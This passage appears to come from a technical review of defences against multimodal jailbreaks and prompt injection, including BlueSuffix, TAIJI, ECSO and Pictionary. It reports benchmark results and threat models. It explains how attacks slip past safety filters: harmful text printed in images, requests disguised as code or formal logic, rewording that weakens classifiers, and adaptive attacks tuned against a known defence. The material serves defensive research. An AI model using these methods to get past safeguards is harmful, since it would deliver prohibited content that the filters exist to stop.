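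The instruction given to the rewriting model can greatly affect how many attacks a safety classifier blocks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, tested classifiers that screen requests before they reach a VLM. WildGuard blocked 92% of attacks when it read an exact transcript of the text in the attack images, but only 42% after a model had reworded the transcripts. The transcripts contained 79.6% of the content words of the original harmful requests, and the reworded versions contained 25.0%. Four other classifiers blocked 42 to 47 percentage points fewer attacks after rewording. Telling the rewording model to state the plain request behind the text recovered 25 to 27 points.

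The BlueSuffix template tells the model to make the risk easier to see, so it is safer in this respect than a neutral paraphrase. But a company that replaced the template with a simple instruction to paraphrase could make the provider's own filter less effective.

### Training the suffix generator

Zhao and colleagues trained GPT-2 by reinforcement learning with the objective

max_π E_{s∼π(·|x̂_t)} [R(y) − β · D_KL(π(·|x̂_t) ‖ π_ref(·|x̂_t))].

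Here π is the generator, which assigns a probability to every possible suffix s, and y is the target model's answer. The reward R(y) is the judge model's score, 1 for a harmless answer and 0 for a harmful one. The second term is a penalty for moving away from π_ref, a frozen copy of the original GPT-2, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The distance between the two models is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

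D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_s π(s) · log(π(s) / π_ref(s)),

which is 0 when both assign the same probabilities.

Suppose there are only two suffixes. Suffix A always leads to a harmless answer, and suffix B does so 60% of the time. The original GPT-2 picks each half the time, for an average reward of 0.8 and no penalty. A generator that always picked A would have an average reward of 1 and a divergence of log 2 ≈ 0.69. Switching to that generator would raise the objective from 0.80 to 0.93 with β = 0.1, but lower it to 0.31 with β = 1.

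The best generator gives each suffix a probability proportional to π_ref(s) · exp(r(s)/β), where r(s) is the share of answers that are harmless when suffix s is added. In the example, it would choose A 98% of the time with β = 0.1 and 60% of the time with β = 1. A larger β therefore leads to more varied suffixes but fewer harmless answers.

Training does not require access to the target model's internals, because the gradient of the average reward is

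∇E[R(y)] = E[R(y) · ∇log π(s | x̂_t)].

The target model's answer enters this formula only through the number R(y), and the only gradient is that of GPT-2's probabilities. Zhao and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that builds on this formula and limits how far one update can change the generator. No gradient passes through the target model's image or text components in their algorithm, although they write that the suffix comes from "bimodal gradients".

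The training prompts were BAP attacks on all 13 topics of MM-SafetyBench, and LLaVA answered them. Since every prompt was an attack, the reward never penalised the generator for making LLaVA refuse an ordinary request. Only the KL penalty discouraged suffixes that the original GPT-2 was unlikely to write, and it did so regardless of their effect on ordinary users.

LLaVA received the images during training, so the generator could learn which suffixes tend to work with images like those. But neither the generator nor the text purifier receives the image. If someone asks "How do I make this?", the generator samples from the same suffixes with the same probabilities whether the picture shows a cake or a weapon.

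### Results against six attacks

The tests covered six attacks, three open models (LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP) and the hosted model Gemini 1.5 Flash. Visual Adversarial Attacks (VAA) and imgJP alter the image, GCG and AutoDAN alter the text, and BAP alters both. The sixth, the vanilla attack, sends an undisguised harmful question with a clean image. The table gives the success rates of the other five attacks on LLaVA.

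| Attack | Prompts | No defence | DiffPure | Safety prompt | DiffPure and safety prompt | BlueSuffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAA | 40 | 57.5% | 42.5% | 50.0% | 35.0% | 0% |
| imgJP | 100 | 75.0% | 45.0% | 34.0% | 19.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 100 | 60.0% | 59.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 27.0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| BAP | 1,680 | 61.0% | 32.5% | 28.4% | 11.8% | 4.7% |

BlueSuffix also reduced the success rate of the first four attacks to zero on the other three models. Against BAP, it lowered the rate from 62.3% to 9.4% on MiniGPT-4 and from 58.5% to 6.8% on InstructBLIP. On Gemini, the rate fell from about 41% to between 0.30% and 0.47%, depending on which open model the attackers used to compute the image.

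On Gemini, a safety prompt alone did nearly as well as BlueSuffix, cutting the success rate of the BAP attack from 41.0% to 2.2%. BlueSuffix had a much larger advantage on LLaVA, a 2023 model with weaker safety training.

The zero success rates come from few prompts, so the true rates could be higher. If an attack succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no success in 40 independent attempts is (1 − p)^40. This is 5% when p is about 7.2%, so the VAA result is compatible with a true rate of 7%. For 100 prompts, the limit is about 3%. The zeros on all four models make high rates less likely, but the results can't simply be pooled because they come from the same prompts. On LLaVA, the adversarial training method CAT let through 2 of 40 VAA attacks (5%). The difference between 2 successes and 0 is too small to show that BlueSuffix is better against this attack.

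When GPT-4o was the text purifier, a model much more capable than LLaVA judged whether each question was risky before LLaVA saw it. Zhao and colleagues also did not compare their defence with a filter in which GPT-4o simply refuses every question it considers risky. Such a filter might have stopped most of the same attacks, so their results don't show how much the rewriting and the suffix add to the detection.

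Another problem is that GPT-4o's ratings determined both which answers earned a reward in training and which attacks counted as successful in the tests. The generator may therefore have learned in part to produce answers that GPT-4o, rather than a person, would rate as harmless.

A second measurement used Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. LLaVA's answers averaged 0.201 under BAP and 0.027 with BlueSuffix. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this service may not be suitable for judging jailbreaks. Politely written instructions for a crime can score very low for toxicity.

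### What each component contributes

Zhao and colleagues tested the components separately and in pairs against BAP. For Gemini, the table uses images computed on LLaVA.

| Components | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.02% | 62.26% | 40.98% |
| Image purifier | 32.47% | 22.83% | 2.73% |
| Text purifier | 22.44% | 18.23% | 1.92% |
| Suffix generator | 22.63% | 16.70% | 1.78% |
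| Image and text purifiers | 18.19% | 14.94% | 1.85% |
| Image purifier and suffix generator | 19.77% | 14.28% | 1.46% |
| Text purifier and suffix generator | 15.42% | 14.11% | 1.35% |
| All three | 4.65% | 9.37% | 0.47% |

On LLaVA, removing any one component from the full defence at least triples the attack success rate. Removing the text purifier raises it the most, and removing the image purifier raises it the least.

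On LLaVA, pairs of components let through 15% to 20% of attacks, compared with the 8% to 12% expected from the single-component rates if the components failed independently. The full defence, with all three components, comes very close to the 4.4% expected on the same assumption. The generator learned from prompts that both purifiers had already processed, which may explain why it works so much better when both are present.

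Adding the suffix generator to the two purifiers cut the remaining successful attacks by 74% on LLaVA, whose answers the generator had been trained on, but by only 37% on MiniGPT-4, another open model. On Gemini it cut them by 75%, but the attack success rate was already down to 1.85%, so the gain was 1.4 percentage points.

These averages don't show that the text purifier, when used without the suffix generator, sometimes strengthened a jailbreak, in some cases even after the image purifier had cleaned the picture. Zhao and colleagues don't say how often this happened. It is possibly because the rewritten text tends to be more detailed and to include further questions about the main topic, which gives the target model more to answer if the hint to refuse fails.

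### New questions and other target models

The generator was trained on BAP prompts from MM-SafetyBench, so a test on different questions is more informative. Zhao and colleagues used RedTeam-2K, which contains 2,000 harmful questions from eight sources. They sent the questions with and without BAP. The ranges for Gemini cover images computed on three open models.

| Target model | Plain, no defence | Plain, BlueSuffix | BAP, no defence | BAP, BlueSuffix |
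|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 33.8% | 8.0% | 80.2% | 7.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 29.2% | 17.0% | 82.2% | 14.9% |
| InstructBLIP | 30.1% | 10.1% | 77.1% | 9.6% |
| Gemini | 3.3% | 2.4–2.9% | 50.1–53.0% | 2.3–2.5% |

With BlueSuffix in place, BAP succeeded no more often than the plain question on any of the four models. The remaining risk came mostly from the target model's own tendency to answer harmful questions, so it depends heavily on which model a company uses.

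The plain questions come with clean images, so the three Gemini results for them are effectively repeats of one test. They range from 2.40% to 2.90%, which roughly indicates how much results vary by chance. The fall from 3.25% without a defence is not much larger than that variation.

This experiment changed the questions but kept the attack that the generator had been trained on. The evidence for transfer between models is also limited because most of the models are related. LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP all use versions of the same language model, Vicuna, so a suffix that works on one has a good chance of working on the others, and Gemini is the only model tested from a different family.

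### Whether the suffix uses the image

Zhao and colleagues argue that the suffix helps the target model combine information from image and text. They support this with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For 50 purified jailbreak prompts, they estimated the mutual information between LLaVA's output and parts of its input. It was 1.41 for the image, 2.78 for the text, 4.37 for both, and 4.47 for both plus the suffix. They call the increase from 4.37 to 4.47 strong evidence that the suffix helps the model use image and text together.

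The increase can't show this. If V is the image, T the text, S the suffix and Y the output, then

I(V, T, S; Y) = I(V, T; Y) + I(S; Y | V, T).

The last term is never negative, so adding a variable can't lower the true mutual information. The mutual information rises whenever the suffix affects the answer at all, so it would also rise if the software added an instruction to answer in French to half of the requests. With only 50 examples, a difference of 0.1 could also come from estimation error.

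If the suffix depended on the image, different images with the same text would lead to different suffixes, and I(S; V | T) would be greater than zero. In BlueSuffix this quantity is zero because the generator receives only the text. The 50 prompts also failed to jailbreak LLaVA with or without a suffix, so the suffix did not change any of their outcomes.

The generator may still have learned suffixes that suit the images common in its training data, such as reminders to the target model to check the picture. Comparing it with a generator trained without images would test this, but Zhao and colleagues did not make that comparison.

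### Limits of the test on ordinary requests

The share of harmless prompts that LLaVA answered properly fell from 81.6% to 78.0%, but this drop is uncertain because the test used only 500 prompts. Treating the two results as independent samples gives a 95% interval for the change that runs from a loss of 8.6 points to a gain of 1.4.

The choice of prompts limits the result more. Zhao and colleagues took them from AlpacaEval, a collection of questions for text-only language models, and paired each one with a harmless image. LLaVA could answer them without using the image, so the test can't show whether DiffPure destroyed details that a user needed. The heavy losses that Fu and colleagues measured for DiffPure on questions about text in photographs would not appear in such a test.

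Most ordinary questions also don't sound dangerous, so AlpacaEval gives the text purifier few opportunities for false alarms. A harder test would use harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to store poisonous cleaning products safely. Zhang, Wang and colleagues used such a benchmark, OR-Bench-Hard, to test defences made of safety classifiers. Qwen2.5-VL refused 25.8% of the benchmark's harmless requests without any defence, and between 29% and 65% with a classifier in front of it, depending on which of five classifiers was used. BlueSuffix might do better than these classifiers, because a false alarm still leaves the decision to the target model. Its published results don't include such a test.

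### A test on a newer model

The original experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and there are few independent tests of BlueSuffix on newer ones. *VERA-V* (2025), which introduces a new jailbreak method, includes a small test on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with 50 harmful requests. The test compares BlueSuffix with ETA, a defence that also evaluates the model's answers.

| Attack | No defence | BlueSuffix | ETA |
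|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 21% | 12% | 14% |
| CS-DJ | 62% | 58% | 14% |
| VERA-V | 80% | 72% | 22% |

BlueSuffix did very little against the two stronger attacks. The fall from 80% to 72% is a difference of about four requests, which could easily be chance. A filter that looks for harmful words in the image did slightly better than BlueSuffix against all three attacks.

These attacks put much of the harmful content in the picture, as words or recognisable objects. DiffPure is designed to preserve such content, and neither text component receives the image. The experiment changed both the target model and the type of attack, so the poor results don't show that BlueSuffix fails on newer models. It might still block BAP on Qwen2.5-VL. People who develop an attack also have little reason to tune a defence against it, and the suffix generator may need training on the new model's answers.

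The separate rates also understate the threat from someone who can try several attacks. If 58% of requests succeed with CS-DJ and 72% with VERA-V, a person who tries both will succeed on at least 72% and possibly on all of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore counted a request as broken if any of eleven attacks worked:

ASR_ens = (1/|B|) · Σ_{b∈B} max_a s_a(b),

where B is the set of harmful requests and s_a(b) is 1 if attack a succeeds on request b. This combined rate was about four times the average rate of the single attacks.

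Average and combined attack success rates can move in opposite directions. SemanticSmooth, a defence that rewrites a prompt in several ways and takes a vote, has a setting for how much to alter the text. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues raised it from 5 to 10, most of the attacks became less effective, and the average success rate fell from 23.5% to 22.0%. But the combined rate, which is the share of requests that at least one attack could get through, rose from 81% to 83%.

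### Safety prompts, AdaShield and UniGuard

Other defences add safety text without rewriting the question. Zhao and colleagues used one such safety prompt as a baseline. It comes from a method that trains a prompt's embeddings, rather than changing its wording, to shift the model's internal representation of harmful requests towards refusal. This training requires access to the model's internals, and a typical API accepts text, not embeddings, so a company using a hosted model would be limited to a safety prompt in ordinary words.

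AdaShield, published in 2024, tells the target model to examine both the image and the question for harm before answering. In its adaptive version, a second language model improves the instructions in advance, and the defence selects the stored instruction that best suits each request. Unlike the BlueSuffix generator, AdaShield doesn't write new text for each request.

UniGuard, also from 2024, adds a computed pattern to the image and a suffix to the text, both optimised to make harmful answers less likely. This uses the attacker's technique for defence. A simpler version uses a fixed suffix that needs no training. *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026) gives this suffix as "DO NOT include harmful content in your response."

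*OmniSafeBench-MM* compares AdaShield and UniGuard on GPT-4o. BlueSuffix is not among the 13 external defences in that comparison.

| Attack | No defence | AdaShield | UniGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS-DJ | 23.0% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| FigStep | 9.7% | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| HIMRD | 12.9% | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| MML | 56.6% | 37.9% | 49.5% |

Neither defence is consistently better. Both are weak against MML, which hides an encoded request in an image and has the model decode it. The VERA-V test also includes CS-DJ and FigStep, but the target models differ, so the figures can't be used to rank BlueSuffix against AdaShield or UniGuard.

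AdaShield can also make a model refuse many ordinary requests. *Tit-for-Tat* (2025), which proposes a competing defence, reports results for the open model Qwen-VL-Chat. On one benchmark, only 4.0% of attacks succeeded with AdaShield, but the model answered only 36.7% of harmless requests. ECSO, which has the model check its own answer, let through 97.1% of harmless requests but also 79.9% of attacks. On a second benchmark, AdaShield let through 7.7% of attacks and 95.7% of harmless requests, so the share of harmless requests it blocks depends heavily on what users ask.

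## Harmful requests that an image states openly

A user might send a photo of a written request for help with fraud and type only a harmless question about what the photo shows. BlueSuffix cleans the photo and may reword the question, but the written request stays legible and the target model still reads it.

### What a perfect purifier does

An ideal purifier P removes the attacker's perturbation δ and returns the original image x, so P(x + δ) = x. An image that states a harmful request openly has no perturbation (δ = 0), so the purifier passes it to the target model unchanged.

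A real purifier could still help by accident if it made the writing unreadable, but an attacker can prevent this by using large letters. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) sets harmful phrases in a font size of 90 on pictures 1,024 pixels wide. Shrinking such a picture to 256 pixels wide would leave the font size at about 22, which is easy to read. The same purifier would make the small print on a receipt unreadable, and an ordinary user can't choose the size of that print.

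Defences that examine only the typed message can also miss harmful requests placed in images. Zhang and colleagues disguised harmful requests as problems in set theory and tested them on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with SAGE, a prompt used to make the model check each request for harm. The attack succeeded 4% of the time when the disguised request was typed and 33% when it appeared in an image. Without SAGE, the image version succeeded 34% of the time, so SAGE had almost no effect on it. On GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, moving the request into the image raised the success rate under SAGE by at most 4 percentage points.

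### FigStep and MM-SafetyBench

Researchers usually measure this weakness with two test sets from 2023. For *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write 500 harmful questions, which they reviewed by hand, with 50 on each of ten topics that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. FigStep gives the model each request as a picture of text, with a neutral typed instruction to complete what the picture shows. The attack succeeded 82.5% of the time on average across six open models.

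Gong and colleagues attribute the result to safety training that covers typed requests but not requests shown in pictures. They also tried detecting text in the image, adding random noise to the image and changing the system prompt, but none of these defences was effective.

MM-SafetyBench pairs each of its 1,680 questions with three images: a generated picture of the question's key phrase, the phrase in print, and both together. The typed question refers to the image instead of naming the harmful thing. The table gives average attack success rates on LLaVA-1.5-7B, with the 13 topics split into two groups.

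| Topics | Typed question only | Generated picture | Printed phrase | Picture and phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight clearly harmful topics, such as malware and fraud | 11.4% | 16.1% | 55.2% | 55.6% |
| Politics, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice | 88.4% | 92.2% | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| All 13 topics | 41.0% | 45.4% | 71.5% | 72.1% |

The model answered most questions about politics and professional advice even when they were typed. Many of these questions are not harmful in themselves, so the average over all topics understates the effect of the images. On the eight harmful topics, most of the danger in these test images came from the printed phrase, which raised the success rate by 44 percentage points, compared with 5 for the generated picture.

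The picture has to be relevant to the request for the attack to work. When Liu and colleagues paired harmful questions with unrelated photographs, LLaVA-1.5 usually refused or gave a warning, and the attack succeeded about 5.1% of the time for illegal activity and 2.3% for hate speech. They suggest that a relevant picture activates the part of the model that developers trained without safety examples, while an unrelated one leaves the safer language model controlling the response.

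Plain pictures of text are less effective on newer hosted models. In the MMJailBench tests, instructions shown in images succeeded less often than typed ones. For example, the set-theory requests succeeded 54% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite when typed and 34% as images. But 34% is still a high rate, and the more elaborate image attacks in the VERA-V test succeeded on well over half of the requests sent to Qwen2.5-VL.

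Neither of the 2023 test sets records how visible the harm is in a request's image and in its text. *MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) labels this, as well as the topic and severity of the harm. The paper tests 17 models but no defences. A defender could still use the labels to see whether a sanitiser fails on the image or on the text.

### TAIJI: reading the words in the picture

TAIJI, the single-query defence by Yin and colleagues, puts the words from the picture into the typed message:

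1. If the image contains text, extract it with optical character recognition (OCR). Otherwise, use the typed message.
2. Pick a key phrase from this text.
3. Add the phrase to the typed message, with an instruction to refuse if it is harmful and to answer the question if it is not.
4. Send the new message and the unchanged image to the target model.

If a picture shows the words "create a virus", the new message includes that phrase and an instruction for the target model to judge it first. The target model still makes the decision, so TAIJI depends on that model's ability to recognise the phrase as harmful.

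Without a defence, attacks from MM-SafetyBench succeeded against Qwen2-VL more than 80% of the time on most topics. TAIJI reduced the success rate of attacks using printed phrases about illegal activity to 0%, with similar results for hate speech, malware, fraud and privacy. It was less effective for financial and legal advice, where the key phrase is often harmless. It also lowered success rates on most topics for CogVLM, another open model.

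The results were much worse on MiniGPT-4, where printed phrases still succeeded at least 84.5% of the time on every topic, down from almost 100%. Part of the difference comes from the scoring. For MiniGPT-4, Yin and colleagues generated five answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them lacked a stock refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". If each answer has a 30% chance of counting as harmful, at least one of the five will count as harmful 83% of the time. Qwen2-VL and CogVLM gave only one answer per prompt, which people reviewed.

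TAIJI also relied on people while it processed requests. They decided whether a picture contained text and adjusted the rewritten messages. In one version they also chose the key phrases, while in the other a small language model called KeyBERT did so. On the FigStep questions, the attack success rate on MiniGPT-4 was 96.2% without a defence, 13.0% when people chose the phrases and 58.7% when KeyBERT chose them. The two versions performed about equally on MM-SafetyBench, probably because its images show little text besides the key phrase. A company cannot put a person between each user and the model, so the KeyBERT result is more realistic.

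TAIJI had little effect on CogVLM's accuracy on ordinary requests. The model answered 123 of 218 harmless questions correctly without TAIJI and 119 to 122 with it. Qwen2-VL improved from 131 correct answers to 149 when people chose the phrases and to 153 when KeyBERT chose them. This gain has no obvious connection to safety, and it shows that the added text can change ordinary answers considerably.

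TAIJI's first step can miss harmful requests in two ways. It ignores the typed message whenever it finds text in the picture, so if a user types a harmful request, a shop sign in the background could supply a harmless key phrase instead. It also extracts only words, so it finds no harmful phrase in a photograph of a weapon.

### ECSO: replacing the picture with a description

*Eyes Closed, Safety On* (ECSO; Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) can cover objects as well as words because it works from a description of the whole image. When the target model flags its own answer as harmful, ECSO has it describe the image and then answer again from the description alone, which takes two more calls. The prompt for the second answer also tells the model to be harmless and ethical.

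The method rests on two observations about five open models. First, on VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful typed questions paired with harmless pictures, four of the models gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time, but all five did so almost every time when the pictures were removed. Second, the models could often recognise harmful answers they had just produced. LLaVA judged more than 95% of 1,000 test answers correctly.

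On the eight clearly harmful topics in MM-SafetyBench, ECSO reduced the share of harmful answers from LLaVA from about 52% to 10% for printed phrases, and from about 51% to 14% for phrases combined with pictures. The 52% and 51% figures are averages of the published results for each topic. The averages that Gou and colleagues print for the undefended model don't match those results and make it look less safe.

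In Gou and colleagues' test on VLSafe, ECSO raised the share of harmless answers from 20.5% to 91.8%. The share was still 85.6% when the model kept the picture and also received the description, so about nine tenths of the gain came from other steps, such as the check and the instruction to be harmless. Removing the picture mattered more on MM-SafetyBench, where the image carries the harmful content. These results only partly support their argument that removing the picture is the key to ECSO's success because the model then relies on the safety training of its language model.

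A description also loses information. If a user asks which of two elephants is closer to the river, a general caption may mention the elephants but not their positions. ECSO reduces this problem by showing the model the question before it writes the description. It also replaces the picture only if the model flags its own first answer, and the five models wrongly flagged between 0% and 4.6% of their answers to harmless questions. LLaVA's accuracy on MMBench, a general test of image understanding, fell only from 64.6% to 64.2%.

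These losses may be larger in applications where most questions depend on fine visual detail. Yin and colleagues give autonomous driving as an example where a text description is not enough. A company could turn ECSO into a one-shot defence by describing every image with a local model and sending only the description, but then every question would be answered without the image, not just those where the check flagged the first answer.

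### An unrelated image and an unexpected result

ECSO can describe a picture only if the request contains one. Zhang and colleagues tested what happens to text attacks when the defender adds a picture. They disguised 100 harmful requests as code and as formal logic, then attached to each an unrelated image of a typed sentence about a mountain landscape on a white strip. The table gives the attack success rates under ECSO on five hosted models.

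| Model | Code, text only | Code, with image | Logic, text only | Logic, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79% | 32% | 67% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68% | 21% | 55% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 83% | 10% | 59% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68% | 4% | 62% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 0% | 56% | 41% |

ECSO barely reduced the success rate of disguised requests sent as text alone. With ECSO in place, attaching an image lowered that rate by up to 73 percentage points, whereas without ECSO it changed the rate by at most 9 points. A blank white picture and an ordinary photograph lowered the rate about as much as an image of the typed sentence, so the content of the image was not important.

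Zhang and colleagues suggest that defences based on captions start a second safety check only when they detect an image. They call this a hypothesis because they cannot inspect the providers' systems. However, their own version of ECSO includes this condition. In their worked example, a request without an image skips the safety check, and the user receives the first answer. ECSO's failure on text alone therefore results largely from how they implemented it. Gou and colleagues had found that models judge their own answers about equally well with and without the picture, so a company could run the check on every request, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

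The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In the same example, the safety check and the final call contain the harmful request in plain words, which a model can refuse much more easily than the disguised version, the only one a real defender receives. The absolute rates also depend on the judge. Four judge models gave rates that differed by a factor of two to four on the same answers to the code attack, mainly because they disagreed about incomplete code. All four found that the image lowered the rate.

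Even without ECSO or any other defence, attaching the image raised refusals of harmless requests to between 20% and 79%, depending on the model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, they rose from 11% to 78%. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 79% of harmless requests with the image of the typed sentence and 62% with a blank image, although ECSO stopped attacks disguised as code about equally well with both.

A company that tested only the complete defence could have blamed ECSO for this drawback. It cannot look inside the provider's system, but it can run the same harmful and harmless requests with each part of its defence switched on and off. It can also read its own code, which probably produced the most surprising result in this study.

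To avoid the extra refusals, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini judge whether each request looked encoded and attached the image only if it did. This detector flagged at most 1% of harmless requests, so refusals on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite returned to 11%. It caught almost all requests disguised as code, but only 12% to 16% of those disguised as formal logic. If the detector catches a share r of attacks, and the attacks it misses are as likely to succeed as the others, the overall rate is

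ASR = r · ASR_image + (1 − r) · ASR_text.

For formal logic on GPT-4o-mini, ASR_image was 4% and ASR_text was 59%. With r = 0.14, the formula gives about 51%, close to the measured 53%. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from requests that the detector misses. A company might not need the image for requests that the detector catches, since it could run the safety check directly or refuse them.

An attacker can also supply the image instead of leaving that to the defender. Zhang and colleagues tested an image containing a written instruction not to refuse. On 50 requests disguised as code for GPT-4o-mini, the success rate under ECSO rose from 6% to 24%, compared with 78% without a defence. Most of the successful answers were incomplete code, so the attacker's gain was probably smaller.

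### Turning untrusted text into a picture

ECSO moves the content of a picture into text, where a model is more likely to refuse a harmful request. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) proposes the reverse for untrusted text. Its defence addresses prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document, email or web page that the model reads for a user. The defence converts this text into an image of black letters on a white background, while the system prompt and the user's request remain text.

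The idea is that developers teach models to follow instructions mainly with text, and use images mainly as material to describe. To test this, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues gave six models pairs of contradictory instructions, such as to reply "HELLO" and to reply "GOODBYE", with one typed and the other in an image. The models followed the typed instruction between 2 and 300 times as often as the one in the image. They could read the instructions in images, because they almost always followed them when there was no typed instruction.

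The defence, called Pictionary, works with any hosted model that accepts images, without adding calls to that model. The table shows attack success rates on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The fixed attacks cover 130 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The adaptive attacks cover a smaller set of banking tasks and come from two automated methods and 144 hours of work by seven experts. An adaptive attack counts as successful if any of the collected prompts works.

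| Model | Fixed, text | Fixed, image | Adaptive, text | Adaptive, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 0.8% | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 7.7% | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% | 12.3% | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 49.2% | 100.0% | 97.8% |

Pictionary made a very large difference for Claude Haiku 4.5 but almost none for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite under adaptive attacks. It improved the results for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 by about one task each.

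In a separate test with user-supplied documents, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues compared Pictionary with DataFilter, a sanitiser that rewrites untrusted text to remove injected instructions. Across three models, 3.6% of attacks succeeded with Pictionary and 12.5% to 32.1% with DataFilter. The models answered 99% to 100% of users' questions correctly with Pictionary and 87% to 88% with DataFilter. None of the attacks was tailored to either defence.

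The conversion does little harm when a model only needs to understand the text. On simulated customer-service tasks, success fell by 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points on three models. Programming is more demanding because one misread character can make an edit fail. On a benchmark of real software problems, success fell from 66% to 56% for GPT-5.4 mini and from 66% to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but stayed at 65% for Kimi-K2.6. Long text has to be split into several pages. When Claude Haiku 4.5 received long documents as a single tall image, its success on ordinary tasks fell from 90% to 14%, partly because the API rejected many of the images. With separate pages, its success rate was 99%. Images usually cost more than the text they replace, but the total cost at most doubled in these tests.

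These results are compatible with FigStep's because the attacker controls different parts of the request. In FigStep, the user is the attacker and types a message telling the model to carry out what the picture shows. In prompt injection, an honest user types the request, and the picture contains only a stranger's text. Pictionary is therefore unsuitable as a defence against jailbreaks by the user, and converting the user's message into an image could weaken refusals on a model that is vulnerable to FigStep.

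It also cannot help when the untrusted material is already an image, such as a scanned invoice or a screenshot, because the attacker's instruction is already in an image, where the defence would have put it. A company that also runs an image purifier should exclude pages drawn by its own software, because they contain no adversarial perturbation and the purifier could make their small print unreadable.

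The protection may shrink as developers train models to act on what they see. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues trained three open models on harmless instructions shown as images, without any examples of attacks. Injected instructions in images then succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often. Training models to operate a computer from screenshots could have the same effect.

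## Attackers who prepare their prompts in secret

A company that deploys a sanitiser does not know which attacks it will face, so the BlueSuffix threat model assumes that attackers design their prompts "secretly and independently" and may mix them with ordinary requests. Zhao and colleagues don't explain the phrase further, and it can mean two things.

Preparing prompts in secret can mean that the defender doesn't see an attack before it arrives. This is realistic because someone who finds a new jailbreak has no reason to show it to the company first, and the company can't treat all its traffic as hostile when attacks arrive among ordinary requests. A test meets this condition if the developers built the defence without using the attack. The BlueSuffix results against VAA, imgJP, GCG and AutoDAN meet it, but BAP's 4.65% success rate on LLaVA does not, because the suffix generator learned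 from BAP prompts on the same benchmark.

Preparing prompts in secret can also mean that the attacker doesn't know the defence, which helps the defender. An attacker who doesn't expect a diffusion model to process an image has little reason to make the perturbation survive that processing. The main BlueSuffix results depend on this advantage, because the attacks in those tests were aimed at models without the defence. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to pass through it.

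Neither meaning limits how often an attacker can try, so Alotaibi and Ahmed record an attacker's knowledge and number of queries as separate parts of a threat model. An attacker who knows nothing about the defence but can send fifty queries may be more dangerous than an expert who can send only one.

### Whether to assume that the attacker knows the defence

Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows how a defence works. This assumption goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the equipment. Only the key should have to stay secret, because an army can replace a key much more easily than a whole system.

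Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, apply the principle to language models. A test in which the attack fails because the attacker lacked information or computing power measures the attacker's limits rather than the strength of the defence. They bypassed 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most of these defences, although the rates originally reported for most were near zero.

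Plug-in defences are also hard to keep secret, because companies tend to build them from published parts. The BlueSuffix code is public, its image purifier uses the diffusion model that the DiffPure developers released, and its rewriting template is printed in the paper. An attacker who guesses that a company uses BlueSuffix can run a copy in front of an open model and practise attacks on that setup without sending the company any requests.

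The reply is that Kerckhoffs was writing about equipment an army takes into the field and can lose. A hosted sanitiser stays on the company's servers. An outsider sees only the answers, and the company can change the components at any time and limit how many requests each user sends. An attacker who practises on a copy also can't be sure it matches the real system, especially if the company has retrained the suffix generator.

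These advantages are limited. There are few well-known purifiers, and an attacker can prepare for several at once. Similarly, some attacks on JPEG compression covered a wide range of quality settings without knowing which one the defender used. Changing the defence only helps if the attacks that beat the old version fail against the new one, and each time the company has to measure again how much the defence degrades performance on clean inputs. Employees and suppliers also know which defence the company runs.

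A company therefore needs to measure its protection both against attackers who don't know the defence and against attackers who do. The difference between the two results shows how much protection it would lose if the defence became known.

### The adaptive test of BlueSuffix

Zhao and colleagues tested BlueSuffix against an attacker who knows its every component, including the trained suffix generator. The attacker runs the jailbreak prompts through BlueSuffix, then applies the BAP attack again to the sanitised images and texts. BlueSuffix sanitises the new prompts before LLaVA receives them.

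The average attack success rate rose from 4.65% to 5.64%. The changes on individual topics were larger. The rate rose from 3.08% to 7.69% for legal advice and from 6.19% to 9.28% for illegal activity, but fell from 7.36% to 6.13% for hate speech. The 1,680 questions cover 13 topics, an average of about 130 per topic, so a change of 4 or 5 percentage points is about six answers.

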